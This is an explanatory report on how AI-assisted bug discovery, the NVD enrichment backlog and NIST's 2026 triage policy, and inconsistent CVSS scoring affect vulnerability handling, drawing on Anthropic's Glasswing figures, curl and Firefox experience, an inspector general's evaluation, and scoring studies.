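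In May Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" in a message that Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reproduces. The project's new rules treat any bug found with AI as public knowledge because the project assumes others will have found it too. According to Tom's Hardware, reporters must send a short report to the maintainer of the affected code and include a reproducer (a test that triggers the fault) that they have verified themselves. According to the kernel's documentation, most of the bugs sent to the security team are ordinary ones that reporters mistook for vulnerabilities.

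Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects saw the same trend, and people from 27 projects, including Django, git and Wireshark, said they did. He calls the poll unscientific, and nobody counted the projects that had not seen the trend.

### Project Glasswing's queue

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest published example of real findings accumulating faster than people can fix them. Alongside its work with partner companies, Anthropic used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, then had outside security firms check some of the results before sending them to maintainers. It publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger of each finding it has reported or plans to report.

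A ledger entry begins as a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full details of the finding. Anthropic reveals the details after the maintainer has had time to release a fix. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that nobody altered the details. The dates on the entries are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records.

The figures in this table come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), two analyses by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, and the first and latest versions of Anthropic's dashboard. The first version is from a copy that Coopersmith (2026) posted to a mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the latest is Anthropic (2026).

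| | 22 May | End of August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Ledger entries | 1,611 | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Fixed, according to the ledger | 27 | 202 | – |

The most quoted version of this funnel runs from 23,019 findings to 1,611 ledger entries, 126 CVEs and 27 patches. It comes from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) and Garrity's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), which gives the patch count as of 21 July. This version makes repair look slower than it was, because the patch count came from a ledger that Anthropic had not updated since its launch in May, when the dashboard already listed 97 patches. VulnCheck compiled the 126 CVEs from its own tracking.

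The better figures still show a long queue. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's models added about 91 candidates a day. Anthropic and its contractors reported about 21 a day, and maintainers patched about three. The number of unreported candidates grew from about 21,400 to 32,900. In June, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the backlog would take 2.4 years to clear at the pace up to then. The same calculation with November's figures gives more than four years, although some candidates will turn out to be duplicates or mistakes.

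In May Anthropic said that a shortage of people to check, report and fix bugs was holding up repairs, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. It also gave two less worrying reasons for the small number of patches. Most findings were still within the usual 90 days that maintainers get before publication, and it was probably missing fixes that projects released without an advisory. The 90 days have since run out for all 1,596 findings reported by May. Even if all 629 patches recorded by November had gone to those findings, about 60% would still have had no recorded fix. Some of them were duplicates or withdrawn, and some fixes may have gone uncounted, but overload looks like the main reason so many had no recorded fix.

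Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also doubted the quality of the findings. At the end of August the ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones, which seemed hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure of 91.4% true positives. But a withdrawn finding isn't necessarily a false positive. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a withdrawal can mean that someone edited an entry and gave it a new hash, or that the bug was already known.

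Garrity's criticism of the bookkeeping is better supported. The dashboard listed 421 patches while the ledger listed 202, and Anthropic later cut three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates of each other. Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that outsiders have to trust figures whose details Anthropic withholds, though some of those details have since appeared in the ledger.

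### What counts as a valid report

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as real. At curl, about one report in six is a vulnerability. Most of the gap comes from what each side counts. Anthropic's rate includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix because they fall outside what the program promises to protect against. Maintainers count only flaws that could hurt a user.

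On 5 November Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects for their maintainers, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a suggested change that would have created the flaw it described. Of the 45 findings, 91% identified a real fault, which is close to Anthropic's rate, and 11% were vulnerabilities.

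| Batch | Reports | Accepted as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories from the GitHub account, July 2026 | 55 | at most 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview on curl | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits review of curl with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 | 1 |
| OSS-Scanner on curl, November 2026 | 45 | 5 |
| Anthropic on Firefox, early 2026 | 112 | 22 |

The Mythos row comes from Garrity's summary of a post by Stenberg. The Trail of Bits figure is from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, written a week after the firm finished, so the count may have risen. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) gives the Firefox figures. These batches are too few and too different to average. Curl has also become stricter during the surge in reports, and now classes as ordinary bugs some far-fetched cases it would once have accepted as vulnerabilities.

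The models also overrate severity. By Garrity's count, among ledger findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% High or Critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that high. By 22 May the outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of the findings that Claude had rated High or Critical, and agreed with that rating for 62.4%. A maintainer who works through the list in Claude's order therefore spends much of the time on flaws that are less urgent than Claude rated them.

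### How Firefox fixed 423 security bugs in a month

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month during 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 of the 423, and Mozilla fixed all of those in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that its earlier experiments, in which models only read the code, produced too many false alarms to be useful. In the new system, a model looks for a bug in one part of the code, then writes and runs a test meant to trigger it. If the test fails, the system doesn't report the bug. Mozilla built this on its existing tools for fuzzing, which means feeding a program odd inputs until it crashes. Many copies could run at once, each on its own file. Mozilla then connected the results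 to its normal process for removing duplicates, ranking bugs and shipping fixes.

Mozilla also saved effort on ranking because it doesn't normally try to build a working attack to see whether a bug is dangerous. If the test shows certain kinds of memory error, Mozilla assumes a determined attacker could use the bug and rates it high. This overstates the danger of some bugs, but fixing one can take less time than arguing about its rating.

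More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. Mozilla had reason to publicise a success, and it doesn't report how many findings it discarded or how many hours the work took. It did make twelve of the bug reports public, so outsiders can check a small sample.

The surge in bug reports was barely visible to Firefox users, and a company that runs Firefox had to install only one update. Mozilla groups the bugs that its own staff find into a few shared CVEs, and three such CVEs in Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs, so Firefox's CVE count rose much less than its number of fixes.

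Reproducers and suggested patches also help smaller teams, but not as much. OSS-Scanner gave curl a reproducer for each of its 45 findings and patches for many of them. A few of the patches were almost exactly right. More often, someone had to read a long report and write the fix, and eleven bugs were still open when Stenberg described the batch. Firefox could spread that work over a large staff, but curl's maintainers were already exhausted.

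Anthropic's response to the shortage includes $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help maintainers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits can pay for drafting patches but don't directly pay maintainers to review them.

SQLite's experience gives some reason to think a surge in reports can subside. Its developers released three updates after a rush of AI-assisted reports that began around April, and by August the reports had become fewer and less important, according to Voss.

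Stenberg is thinking of withdrawing curl from OSS-Scanner if its findings stay as trivial as November's, none of which the team rated above low severity. Seven weeks before that batch, an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner reported one of curl's worst flaws in years, a memory error that could let a malicious server run commands on the machine of someone uploading a file. The report included a complete, working reproduction. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

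## What happened at the National Vulnerability Database, 2024 to 2026

After a CVE is published, NVD analysts add the product names and scores that scanners and ranking tools need. In February 2024, two years before the surge in AI-found flaws, the NVD almost stopped enriching new CVEs, while CNAs went on publishing about 3,300 a month. The next two years provide evidence on how a backlog forms and what breaks when the data are missing.

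### A lapsed contract and a missing $3.8 million

The analysts who enrich CVEs work for a contractor. Their contract lapsed in February 2024 and NIST did not award a new one until May, according to *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), a critical review by the Office of Inspector General at the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department. NIST's managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a different contractor, because only a small business could hold the contract and a larger company had bought the existing contractor in January 2021.

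At the same time, the NVD lost its funding from CISA. CISA had given NIST nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 fiscal year, about half of the database's funding, and gave nothing in 2024. That April, NIST told users that the backlog came from a growing number of vulnerabilities and "a change in interagency support", presumably the loss of CISA's money.

The inspector general and NIST disagree about who was responsible for the gap. The inspector general says the head of the division that runs the NVD was unwilling to ask for more money, and that NIST's leaders transferred some only after enrichment had been stopped for more than a month. In comments printed with the evaluation, NIST's lawyers say the division did ask. They add that NIST's laboratory budget had fallen by about $20 million, and that NIST found one-time sums of $2.285 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025. They accept that these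 sums did not cover the whole deficit.

The lawyers also wanted the evaluation to mention that the lapse coincided with the spread of AI and rapid growth in discovered flaws. The timing gives little reason to think AI caused the lapse. Enrichment stopped in the month the contract ended, and Gamblin still put AI-found CVEs at under 1% of the total in early 2026. Rising volume mattered more afterward, when it kept NIST from catching up.

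On 29 May 2024 NIST announced the new contract and said it expected to clear the backlog by the end of the fiscal year, four months later. The inspector general calculated that clearing the backlog of about 13,000 CVEs in that time would have meant processing some 3,250 old CVEs a month on top of all the new ones, or about 6,200 in total. NIST had never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The new analysts did not finish training until November, and some of them also answered emails and worked on other programmes. Even a fully trained team doing nothing but enrichment would have managed only about 5,300 a month, so the target was unreachable from the start. In November NIST conceded that its estimate had been "optimistic".

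### CISA's stopgap

CISA launched its own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, in May 2024 and invited NIST to announce it jointly, but NIST did not. Vulnrichment produced the same kinds of data as the NVD, plus answers to the SSVC questions.

CISA's scores and weakness types should have saved NIST a good deal of work. The NVD's website began showing them in July 2024, but NIST's internal system required its analysts to fill in every field before publishing a record, and could not credit a field to anyone else. NIST was unwilling to present CISA's work as its own, and the problem lasted until March 2025. The inspector general thought this was a poor reason for delay, since both are federal agencies reading the same public documents.

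The two programmes also duplicated each other's work. The inspector general counted at least 21,000 cases between May 2024 and December 2025 in which both agencies did the same task for the same CVE. The duplication cost NIST about $200,000. CISA often published its answer while an NVD analyst was still working on the record. Both agencies used the same contractor.

In December 2024 CISA stopped writing CPE statements, the product data that many scanners use for matching. Writing them had taken up most of its analysts' enrichment time. Few other organisations write them, and NIST was left as the only government source. CISA's Vulnrichment program still supplies severity scores, but most CNAs do too.

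The CPE work is slow because an analyst has to establish which versions the flaw affects and, if the product isn't in NIST's dictionary of standard names, create an entry for it. Vendors send corrections by email, and an analyst enters each one by hand. Some vendors write their own CPE statements, but even large ones have struggled with the format, so analysts often redo the statements. The inspector general estimated that analysts spent 80% of enrichment time on CPE statements and severity scores, and most of that on CPE statements. AI-assisted discovery seems to be making the work even slower. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said that new discovery tools based on language models were largely responsible for growth in the number of CPE names, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

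The backlog delayed even the most urgent records. NIST told the inspector general that it put flaws in CISA's KEV catalog near the front of the queue, but it had not set a time limit for analysing them. The inspector general judged one weekday reasonable and checked 226 flaws that were still unanalysed when they joined the catalog between February 2024 and December 2025. NIST missed that limit for 34% of them. At the time, federal agencies had two weeks to fix such flaws (CISA has since issued new deadlines), so a late CPE statement could use up part of that time.

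### A record year that was not enough

In April 2025 NIST began marking CVEs from before 2018 as "Deferred", Infosecurity Magazine reported that month. By Jericho's count, the number of deferred records rose from 20,000 to 94,600 in about three weeks, far more than NIST had first indicated. The change had little effect on new flaws. NIST had already enriched the deferred records, and the label meant that it would not go back to them when somebody changed an entry.

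NIST also raised its target for how many CVEs each analyst should process, and in June 2025 it told analysts not to score a CVE's severity if someone else already had. Analysts enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs that year, 45% more than in any previous year. *Two Months In* (Bos, 2026) reports that this was 130% more than in 2024, which implies about 18,300 for that year.

| Year | CVEs published (Epoch AI) | CVEs the NVD enriched | Shortfall |
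|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 39,718 | about 18,300 | about 21,400 |
| 2025 | 47,801 | nearly 42,000 | about 5,800 |

The two shortfalls add up to about 27,200, and the inspector general put the backlog at the end of 2025 at just over 27,000. The figures are too rough to expect such a close match, but it suggests that nearly four-fifths of the backlog dated from 2024. In 2025, NIST's most productive year, the NVD worked fast enough to have handled every CVE published in 2024. But CNAs published 20% more CVEs in 2025 than in 2024, so the backlog kept growing.

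Users had trouble following any of this. Two important figures on the NVD's public dashboard were wrong from at least March to July 2025. By the end of 2025, NIST had made no public statement about the backlog for more than nine months and had not set a new date for clearing it.

### The policy of 15 April 2026

NIST changed its policy eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and well before the steepest rise in CVEs. To justify the change, NIST cited a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025 and a further rise of nearly a third in the first quarter of 2026. The 263% figure depends on a low count for 2020, and The Stack's higher count would make the rise about 150%. With either count, ordinary growth and a funding gap had overwhelmed the NVD before most of the AI-found flaws arrived.

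The database still lists every CVE, but NIST now plans to enrich only those that fall into at least one of three classes:

- CVEs in CISA KEV, which NIST aims to enrich within one business day of the listing
- CVEs in software that the US federal government uses
- CVEs in critical software, as defined by Executive Order 14028 of 2021

The executive order defines software as critical if it runs with high privileges, controls access to data, networks or industrial equipment, performs a function on which other security depends, or directly relies on software that does any of these. The categories listed in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* include operating systems, web browsers, identity systems, security products, remote-access tools and backup software. Open-source programs in these categories qualify, as do some of the libraries inside them.

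All other CVEs get the status "Not Scheduled". According to NIST's *Vulnerability Status*, the data feed for third-party software still uses the older label "Deferred", so a tool and the website can show different labels for the same status.

NIST changed three other practices at the same time. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has given one, although an analyst who notices that a score conflicts with the CVSS rules or the public facts may still add another. It used to re-examine every enriched record that was later modified, but now does so only if it learns of a change that materially affects its data. Anyone who thinks NIST has passed over an important CVE, or who wants a new score or analysis, can email the NVD. NIST promises to review requests but gives no time limit for acting on them.

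NIST also set aside the old backlog by marking unenriched CVEs that had entered the NVD before 1 March 2026 as "Not Scheduled". It will apply the new criteria to them only as resources allow. *NVD Gives Up* (Jericho, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 32,495 CVEs awaiting analysis on 14 April and 3,255 the next day, so NIST had set aside about 29,200.

The dashboard's total for "Not Scheduled" was much larger, at 123,755, or over a third of all CVEs ever published. Most of these were the 94,546 that NIST had deferred since 2025. *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability* (Jericho, 2026) tracked the total as it fell in steps of nearly 20,000 to 46,788 by 7 May, and found no explanation for where the records had gone. NIST had announced that it was moving the records deferred in 2025, in batches, to "Modified After Enrichment", a category that Jericho had left out of the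 comparison as irrelevant. Subtracting all 94,546 from the 123,755 leaves about 29,200 again.

### What breaks when the data are missing

Bos tallied the outcomes for CVEs published in the policy's first two months. Bos's company sells replacement data to NVD users, so it benefits if NIST's data look inadequate, but the total is consistent with Epoch AI's figures for those months.

| CVEs published 15 April to 15 June 2026 | Number | Share |
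|---|---|---|
| All except rejected ones | 13,441 | 100% |
| NIST selected for enrichment | 8,342 | 62% |
| Not Scheduled | 5,099 | 38% |
| NIST had analysed by mid-June | 6,759 | 50% |
| Had a CPE statement from NIST | 6,755 | 50% |
| Had a CVSS score from NIST | 2,645 | 20% |

Half of the new CVEs therefore had no product data from NIST. Among those that were analysed, the median time to analysis fell from more than ten days for January's CVEs to under two for June's, although June's figure is too low because it leaves out CVEs still waiting.

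A missing CPE statement does the most damage, because the scanner raises no alert and nobody knows to look further. Under the new policy, this could happen with a dental booking system that no federal agency uses. If the system has a serious flaw and NIST marks the CVE "Not Scheduled", practices whose scanners rely on NIST's data aren't warned, while attackers can read the public description.

Commercial products with few federal users are the most exposed, because OSV still covers open-source packages and NIST's priority classes include operating systems and browsers. Organisations that use them can buy data from a private supplier or read vendors' notices themselves, but small organisations often lack the money or time.

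Most CVEs without a NIST score probably have one from somebody else, so the gap in severity scores is less serious than it looks in the table. According to the inspector general, nearly 80% of the organisations that submit CVEs included a score by August 2025, and CISA supplied scores for submissions without one. Users have lost a second opinion from an organisation that didn't make the product. NIST argued that vendors may understate the severity of their own flaws, but the inspector general pointed out that NIST had produced no evidence of this. Scorers often disagree even when none of them has a stake in the result.

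Many service contracts set deadlines by severity, for example 15 days for a Critical flaw and 30 for a High one, so a flaw with no score has no deadline. A tool that sorts by score may also put it at the bottom of the list. If the only score comes from a different organisation, the deadline can change. Under the new policy, NIST would probably not have scored the n8n flaw, which it rated 8.8 (High). A company that used to follow NIST's scores would have had to use GitHub's 9.9 and treat the flaw as Critical.

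Some rules specifically required NIST's score. Bos cites FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, which required providers to use NIST's CVSS version 3 score. In the first two months of the policy, four out of five new CVEs had no such score, so providers could not follow the rule as written. NIST accepts requests for a score, but a provider with hundreds of findings cannot realistically email NIST about each one.

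### Priority by known exploitation comes late

Putting flaws in CISA's KEV catalog first makes sense because they have proved dangerous, but a flaw is listed only after an attack. The n8n flaw was listed 82 days after publication. If NIST had not counted n8n as federal or critical software, it would have added the CPE name to the flaw's record on about day 83 under the new policy. Until then, when an early patch was most useful, scanners that relied on that name would have missed the flaw.

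The catalog is also small. It held 1,559 flaws in mid-April 2026, when the security company Flashpoint, which owns VulnDB, had counted more than 7,000 exploited flaws, according to Jericho. The counts aren't directly comparable, since Flashpoint's includes more than 800 flaws without a CVE number, which the NVD could not enrich. Even so, many exploited CVEs will never qualify for enrichment through CISA KEV and can qualify only through the software they affect.

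NIST has not published a list of the federal software it has in mind. Jericho doubts it could, because many agencies don't know exactly what they run. The 62% that NIST selected in the first two months shows that it reads the criteria fairly broadly, but nobody outside NIST can tell in advance whether a particular product will qualify.

### One funder behind several systems

In April 2025, a year before the new policy, CISA extended the federal contract that funds MITRE to run the CVE Program just before it expired. Without the CVE list, the NVD would have nothing to copy, and CISA KEV and EPSS would have no shared numbers for identifying flaws.

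The money at issue in both crises came from CISA, which paid for about half of the NVD until 2023 and funds the CVE Program, Vulnrichment and CISA KEV. The sums are small for systems that defenders everywhere use. CISA's share of $3.8 million implies that the NVD cost about $7.5 million in 2023, and NIST counted about 300,000 visitors a day in the spring of 2026. When CISA stopped paying its share, no other user of the database had an arrangement to make up the difference. The April 2026 policy makes the NVD more dependent on CISA, because the KEV catalog now determines which flaws NIST enriches first.

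The funding scare led to plans for an independent CVE Foundation, which would take over the programme and seek money from other sources. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened a European Vulnerability Database in May 2025. A 2022 EU directive had already required the database, so the scare made it look more urgent but did not cause it. GCVE, based in Luxembourg, lets organisations issue their own identifiers without a central authority.

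These alternatives protect some parts of the system better than others. A second database keeps the records available if the first one disappears, but it may not produce the data itself. GCVE's page on the n8n flaw, for example, reproduces NIST's CPE entry, so a copy like this has a gap wherever the NVD does. If several bodies issue numbers, one flaw can get several of them, which the CVE list exists to prevent. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho of ENISA, quoted by Help Net Security, wants to keep the shared CVE list while spreading the work and funding among more organisations. ENISA is applying to become one of the top-level bodies that oversee CNAs.

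Proposals in Washington would instead strengthen CISA's role. A planned amendment, reported in June, would write that role into the 2027 defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). In August CISA officials warned Congress against rules so rigid that the programme could not adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A law would make another lapse less likely, but the programme would still depend on one government's budget.

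CISA also published a framework for better CVE records in September 2026. It proposes measures such as the share of records that meet defined quality criteria, but sets no targets or deadlines (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). Experts quoted in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) complained that the framework doesn't deal with software identifiers. That is a serious omission, since the NVD has had the most trouble supplying product names.

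### Failure or triage

Jericho calls the April policy giving up. He argues that NIST had years of warning and a generous budget, more than $6 million in 2019, and that VulnDB's team did more thorough work for a fraction of the price. Jericho has long experience with VulnDB, a commercial rival to the NVD, and he gives no figures for its costs to support the comparison. But the inspector general, who has no commercial interest in the matter, was similarly critical of the management, finding that NIST had no strategic plan for the NVD and no internal plan for meeting its 2024 target.

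The inspector general's office also surveyed people who had signed an April 2024 open letter complaining about the NVD. Of those who replied, 75% said they relied on it less than before the backlog, but 80% agreed that it provides data they can't get elsewhere. They had already complained, so they aren't a neutral sample, but they also had good reason to leave if a good free substitute existed.

The argument for the policy is that NIST has finally begun to triage. On the day of the announcement, Booth told a conference that NIST wanted to concentrate on the vulnerabilities "that are important, not the ones that are unimportant." Attackers use only a small share of CVEs, and time spent on an obscure plugin leaves analysts less time for a firewall. The policy also implemented advice from a draft the inspector general had given NIST two weeks earlier, particularly on duplicate severity scores.

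Both readings are partly right. Mismanagement and lost funding created most of the backlog, but by 2026 choosing which vulnerabilities to analyze was better than pretending to keep up with all of them. Analysts had been choosing informally since 2024, and published criteria at least tell users what to expect. But the criteria follow the needs of the US government, so a policy that works as triage for federal agencies is closer to a withdrawal of service for a small business with unusual software.

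The quality of the triage depends on what share of exploited flaws it covers before anyone knows of an attack. Nobody has published that figure. It could be calculated fairly easily from public data by checking how many of the CVEs added to CISA KEV or VulnCheck KEV after 15 April 2026 had the status "Not Scheduled" the day before they were listed.

The policy may also fail to keep the queue short. In the policy's first two months, NIST analysed about 3,400 of the new CVEs a month, roughly the same pace as in 2025. In November CNAs published 17,223 CVEs. If 62% still qualified for priority, NIST would have had about 10,700 to analyse that month, three times what it was handling in spring. The true share may be higher, because much of the growth since July has come from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, whose products include operating systems and other critical software. Unless the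 NVD has become much faster since June, a new backlog is building among the flaws that NIST chose to put first. In August NIST asked the public for ideas on modernising the database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

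## Whether severity scores are consistent and meaningful

Since NIST stopped routinely adding its own score, most new CVEs have had a single public severity score, usually from the CNA that published the record. An organisation that sets patch deadlines by severity assumes that another competent person would have scored the flaw about the same, and that a higher score means the flaw deserves attention sooner. Researchers have tested both assumptions, and neither holds up well.

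### Different people, same flaw

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each used version 3.1 to score four flaws from short written descriptions.

The researchers first asked experienced scorers which metrics cause arguments, then focused on three: Attack Vector (where the attacker has to be), User Interaction (whether a victim has to act) and Scope. They chose common kinds of flaw that make these metrics hard to judge, and took the correct answers from CVSS's official examples.

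Two of the flaws allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker uses a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. In the "reflected" kind, the victim has to follow a link the attacker prepared, while in the "stored" kind, the code is saved on the site and runs for anyone who opens the page.

| Metric | Flaw | Official answer | Raters who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Chrome, attacked through an image in a PDF | Network | about 70% |
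| Attack Vector | Adobe Acrobat, attacked through a PDF | Local | about 60% |
| Attack Vector | Banking app that accepts fake certificates | Network | about 60% |
| User Interaction | Reflected cross-site scripting | Required | 76% |
| User Interaction | Stored cross-site scripting | Required | 58% |
| Scope | Both cross-site scripting flaws | Changed | about 40% |
| Scope | Chrome, Acrobat and a database flaw | Unchanged | about 60% |

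User Interaction has only two possible answers, so 58% is not much better than chance. The official examples count opening the page as an action by the victim, but many raters did not.

The results for Scope are worse than the table suggests. About 60% of raters chose "unchanged" for every one of the five flaws, including the two for which it was wrong, so their answers hardly depended on the flaw. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Scope is also the metric GitHub and NIST disagreed on when scoring the n8n flaw.

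Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the same flaws, and 68% changed the severity band of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed band, 24 to a lower one and 27 to a higher one. This nearly even split looks more like noise than people learning to score better.

Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how well people scored vulnerabilities. Those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read them.

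The survey overstates disagreement about a typical CVE, because the researchers picked troublesome metrics. At work, the participants would also know more about each flaw, and colleagues would often check their scores. But the difficult cases included the types of flaw at the top of a standard list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, so scorers see them all the time. An earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, which Wunder and colleagues cite, used mostly randomly chosen flaws and the older CVSS version 2. In that survey, 38% of the ratings fell in a different severity band from the NVD's.

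### How one metric moves a deadline

The reflected cross-site scripting flaw in the survey was CVE-2019-20512, in the online-course platform Open edX. NIST judged that anyone on the internet could exploit it easily without an account, but that a victim had to act. It also judged that the scope changed, and that the effects on confidentiality and integrity were low, with none on availability. A second scorer might agree on everything except the need for a victim to act, which about a quarter of Wunder's raters would reject.

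The impact part of the score is the same for both. Two low impacts combine to 1 − (1 − 0.22)² = 0.392, which the formula for a changed scope converts to 2.73. The exploitability part differs only in its last factor, which is 0.62 if the victim must act and 0.85 if not.

| | NIST: victim must act | Second scorer: no action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84 | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89 |
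| Total × 1.08 | 6.01 | 7.14 |
| Score, rounded up | 6.1, Medium | 7.2, High |

If a contract allows 30 days for High flaws and 90 for Medium ones, that single answer changes the deadline by 60 days. If the two scorers also disagreed about scope, the possible scores would range from 5.4 to 7.2.

Wordfence, a company that tracks flaws in WordPress plugins, and the NVD gave CVE-2023-7063 different severity levels because they disagreed about the User Interaction metric. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026), the largest comparison of public scores so far, includes this case as an example.

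A lower threshold would make this disagreement harmless. According to *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018), the payment-card industry's security standard required patching at a score of 4.0 or more, and every version of the Open edX score is above that. But a low threshold selects far more flaws, including ones that some scorers don't consider vulnerabilities. One flaw in the survey was a router login cookie that lacked a protective setting, which makes other attacks easier but does no harm alone. NIST had scored this flaw 6.1, while 7% of the raters scored it zero.

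One participant had already decided how serious an issue was and admitted to arbitrarily picking "Physical" as the attack vector to force a low score. A vendor that wanted to avoid a deadline could do the same, and readers could not tell from the published vector.

### When the vendor and NIST both score

Zhang and colleagues collected 44,180 CVEs, published up to January 2025, that both a CNA and the NVD had scored under CVSS 3.1. At 73% of the CNAs, the CNA's ratings for a typical CVE differed from the NVD's in at least one of the eight metrics. Their regression tables imply that the final scores differed for 26,931 of 43,997 CVEs, or 61%.

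That share is probably too high for CVEs in general. NVD analysts told the researchers that when the NVD analyses a CVE but publishes no score of its own, readers may take this as agreement with the CNA. Counting every CVE scored only by a CNA as agreement lowers the share with different scores to about 37%. That figure is too low, since a missing NVD score can also mean that nobody checked.

The disagreements concentrate on the impact metrics, Attack Complexity, User Interaction and Privileges Required. VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, typically differed from the NVD on three of the eight metrics. Of the 20 largest CNAs, Oracle agreed most closely with the NVD.

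The researchers also grouped CVEs that had identical descriptions, weakness types and products. Microsoft gave different scores to CVEs in the same group in 75 of 159 groups, the NVD did so in 62 of the same 159, and Cisco in only 4 of its 41. Microsoft reuses stock sentences, so two different flaws in Windows can share a description and deserve different scores. These figures therefore reflect uninformative descriptions as much as careless scoring, and an outsider who has only the description cannot check the score.

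Some disagreement is legitimate. The researchers discussed their results with the NVD, six CNAs and seven other experts, and heard that a Linux distributor may rightly score a flaw lower than the original developers do, because its version has extra protection on by default. Vendors disagreed with the NVD especially often about Attack Complexity, which takes detailed knowledge of the product to judge. NVD analysts see only public documents and may assume the worst when details are missing, so in such cases the vendor's score is likely to be better.

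NIST worried that vendors understate the severity of their own flaws. Zhang and colleagues report the opposite, that when vendors disagree with the NVD they score about 1.2 points higher. But that figure is a regression coefficient that compares vendors with other kinds of CNA, not with the NVD. Adding the equation's constant of −1.48 gives a predicted gap of about −0.3 for an ordinary vendor, which suggests that vendors score slightly below the NVD on average. Security researchers who act as CNAs score about 2 points below it. The equation explains only 12% of the variation in the gaps, so individual vendors may score well above or below the NVD. The evidence doesn't show widespread understatement by vendors, but it doesn't rule out understatement by any particular vendor.

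NIST now adds a second score mainly when the first looks wrong, so users can no longer see most of these disagreements. The disagreements will also be harder to study, because the pairs of scores in future data will come disproportionately from cases where the first score was bad. Zhang and colleagues found that disagreement had been falling since 2025, and it may now be difficult to tell whether that continues.

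The choice of source also affects software trained to predict scores. Models that the researchers trained on one organisation's scores lost up to 40% of their accuracy on another's, because they had partly learned the first organisation's scoring habits.

### Whether high scores go with attacks

Even if everyone scored flaws the same way, the scores might still be a poor guide to which ones attackers use. *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) is the classic test of this, and it uses the method that linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s.

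About half of attacked flaws score 9 or higher, but that means little until one knows how many unattacked flaws do. A case-control study of smoking and disease makes the same kind of comparison, between how many patients smoked and how many similar people without the disease did. The unattacked flaws also have to be similar to the attacked ones, because the NVD lists many flaws in obscure programs, and an antivirus company might never notice an attack on one of those, whatever its score.

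*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013), the preprint of the study, gives detailed results, though its figures differ from the final paper's. It used 49,599 flaws from the NVD and 1,277 that the antivirus company Symantec had seen in attacks. The researchers drew random samples of NVD flaws that resembled the attacked ones, repeated the draw 400 times, and reported the middle result.

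| CVSS score (version 2) | Attacked | Not attacked | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or higher | 48 | 912 | 5.0% |
| Below 6 | 4 | 285 | 1.4% |

A rule of patching everything that scores 6 or higher would have covered 92% of the flaws that were attacked, but it would have meant patching 77% of all flaws. Of the flaws it selected, 5.0% were attacked, compared with 4.2% of all flaws, so it did only about 1.2 times better than picking at random. Most of the flaws that nobody attacked also scored 6 or higher, so a high score gave little reason to worry. A low score was a somewhat better reason to wait, though 8% of the attacked flaws scored below 6.

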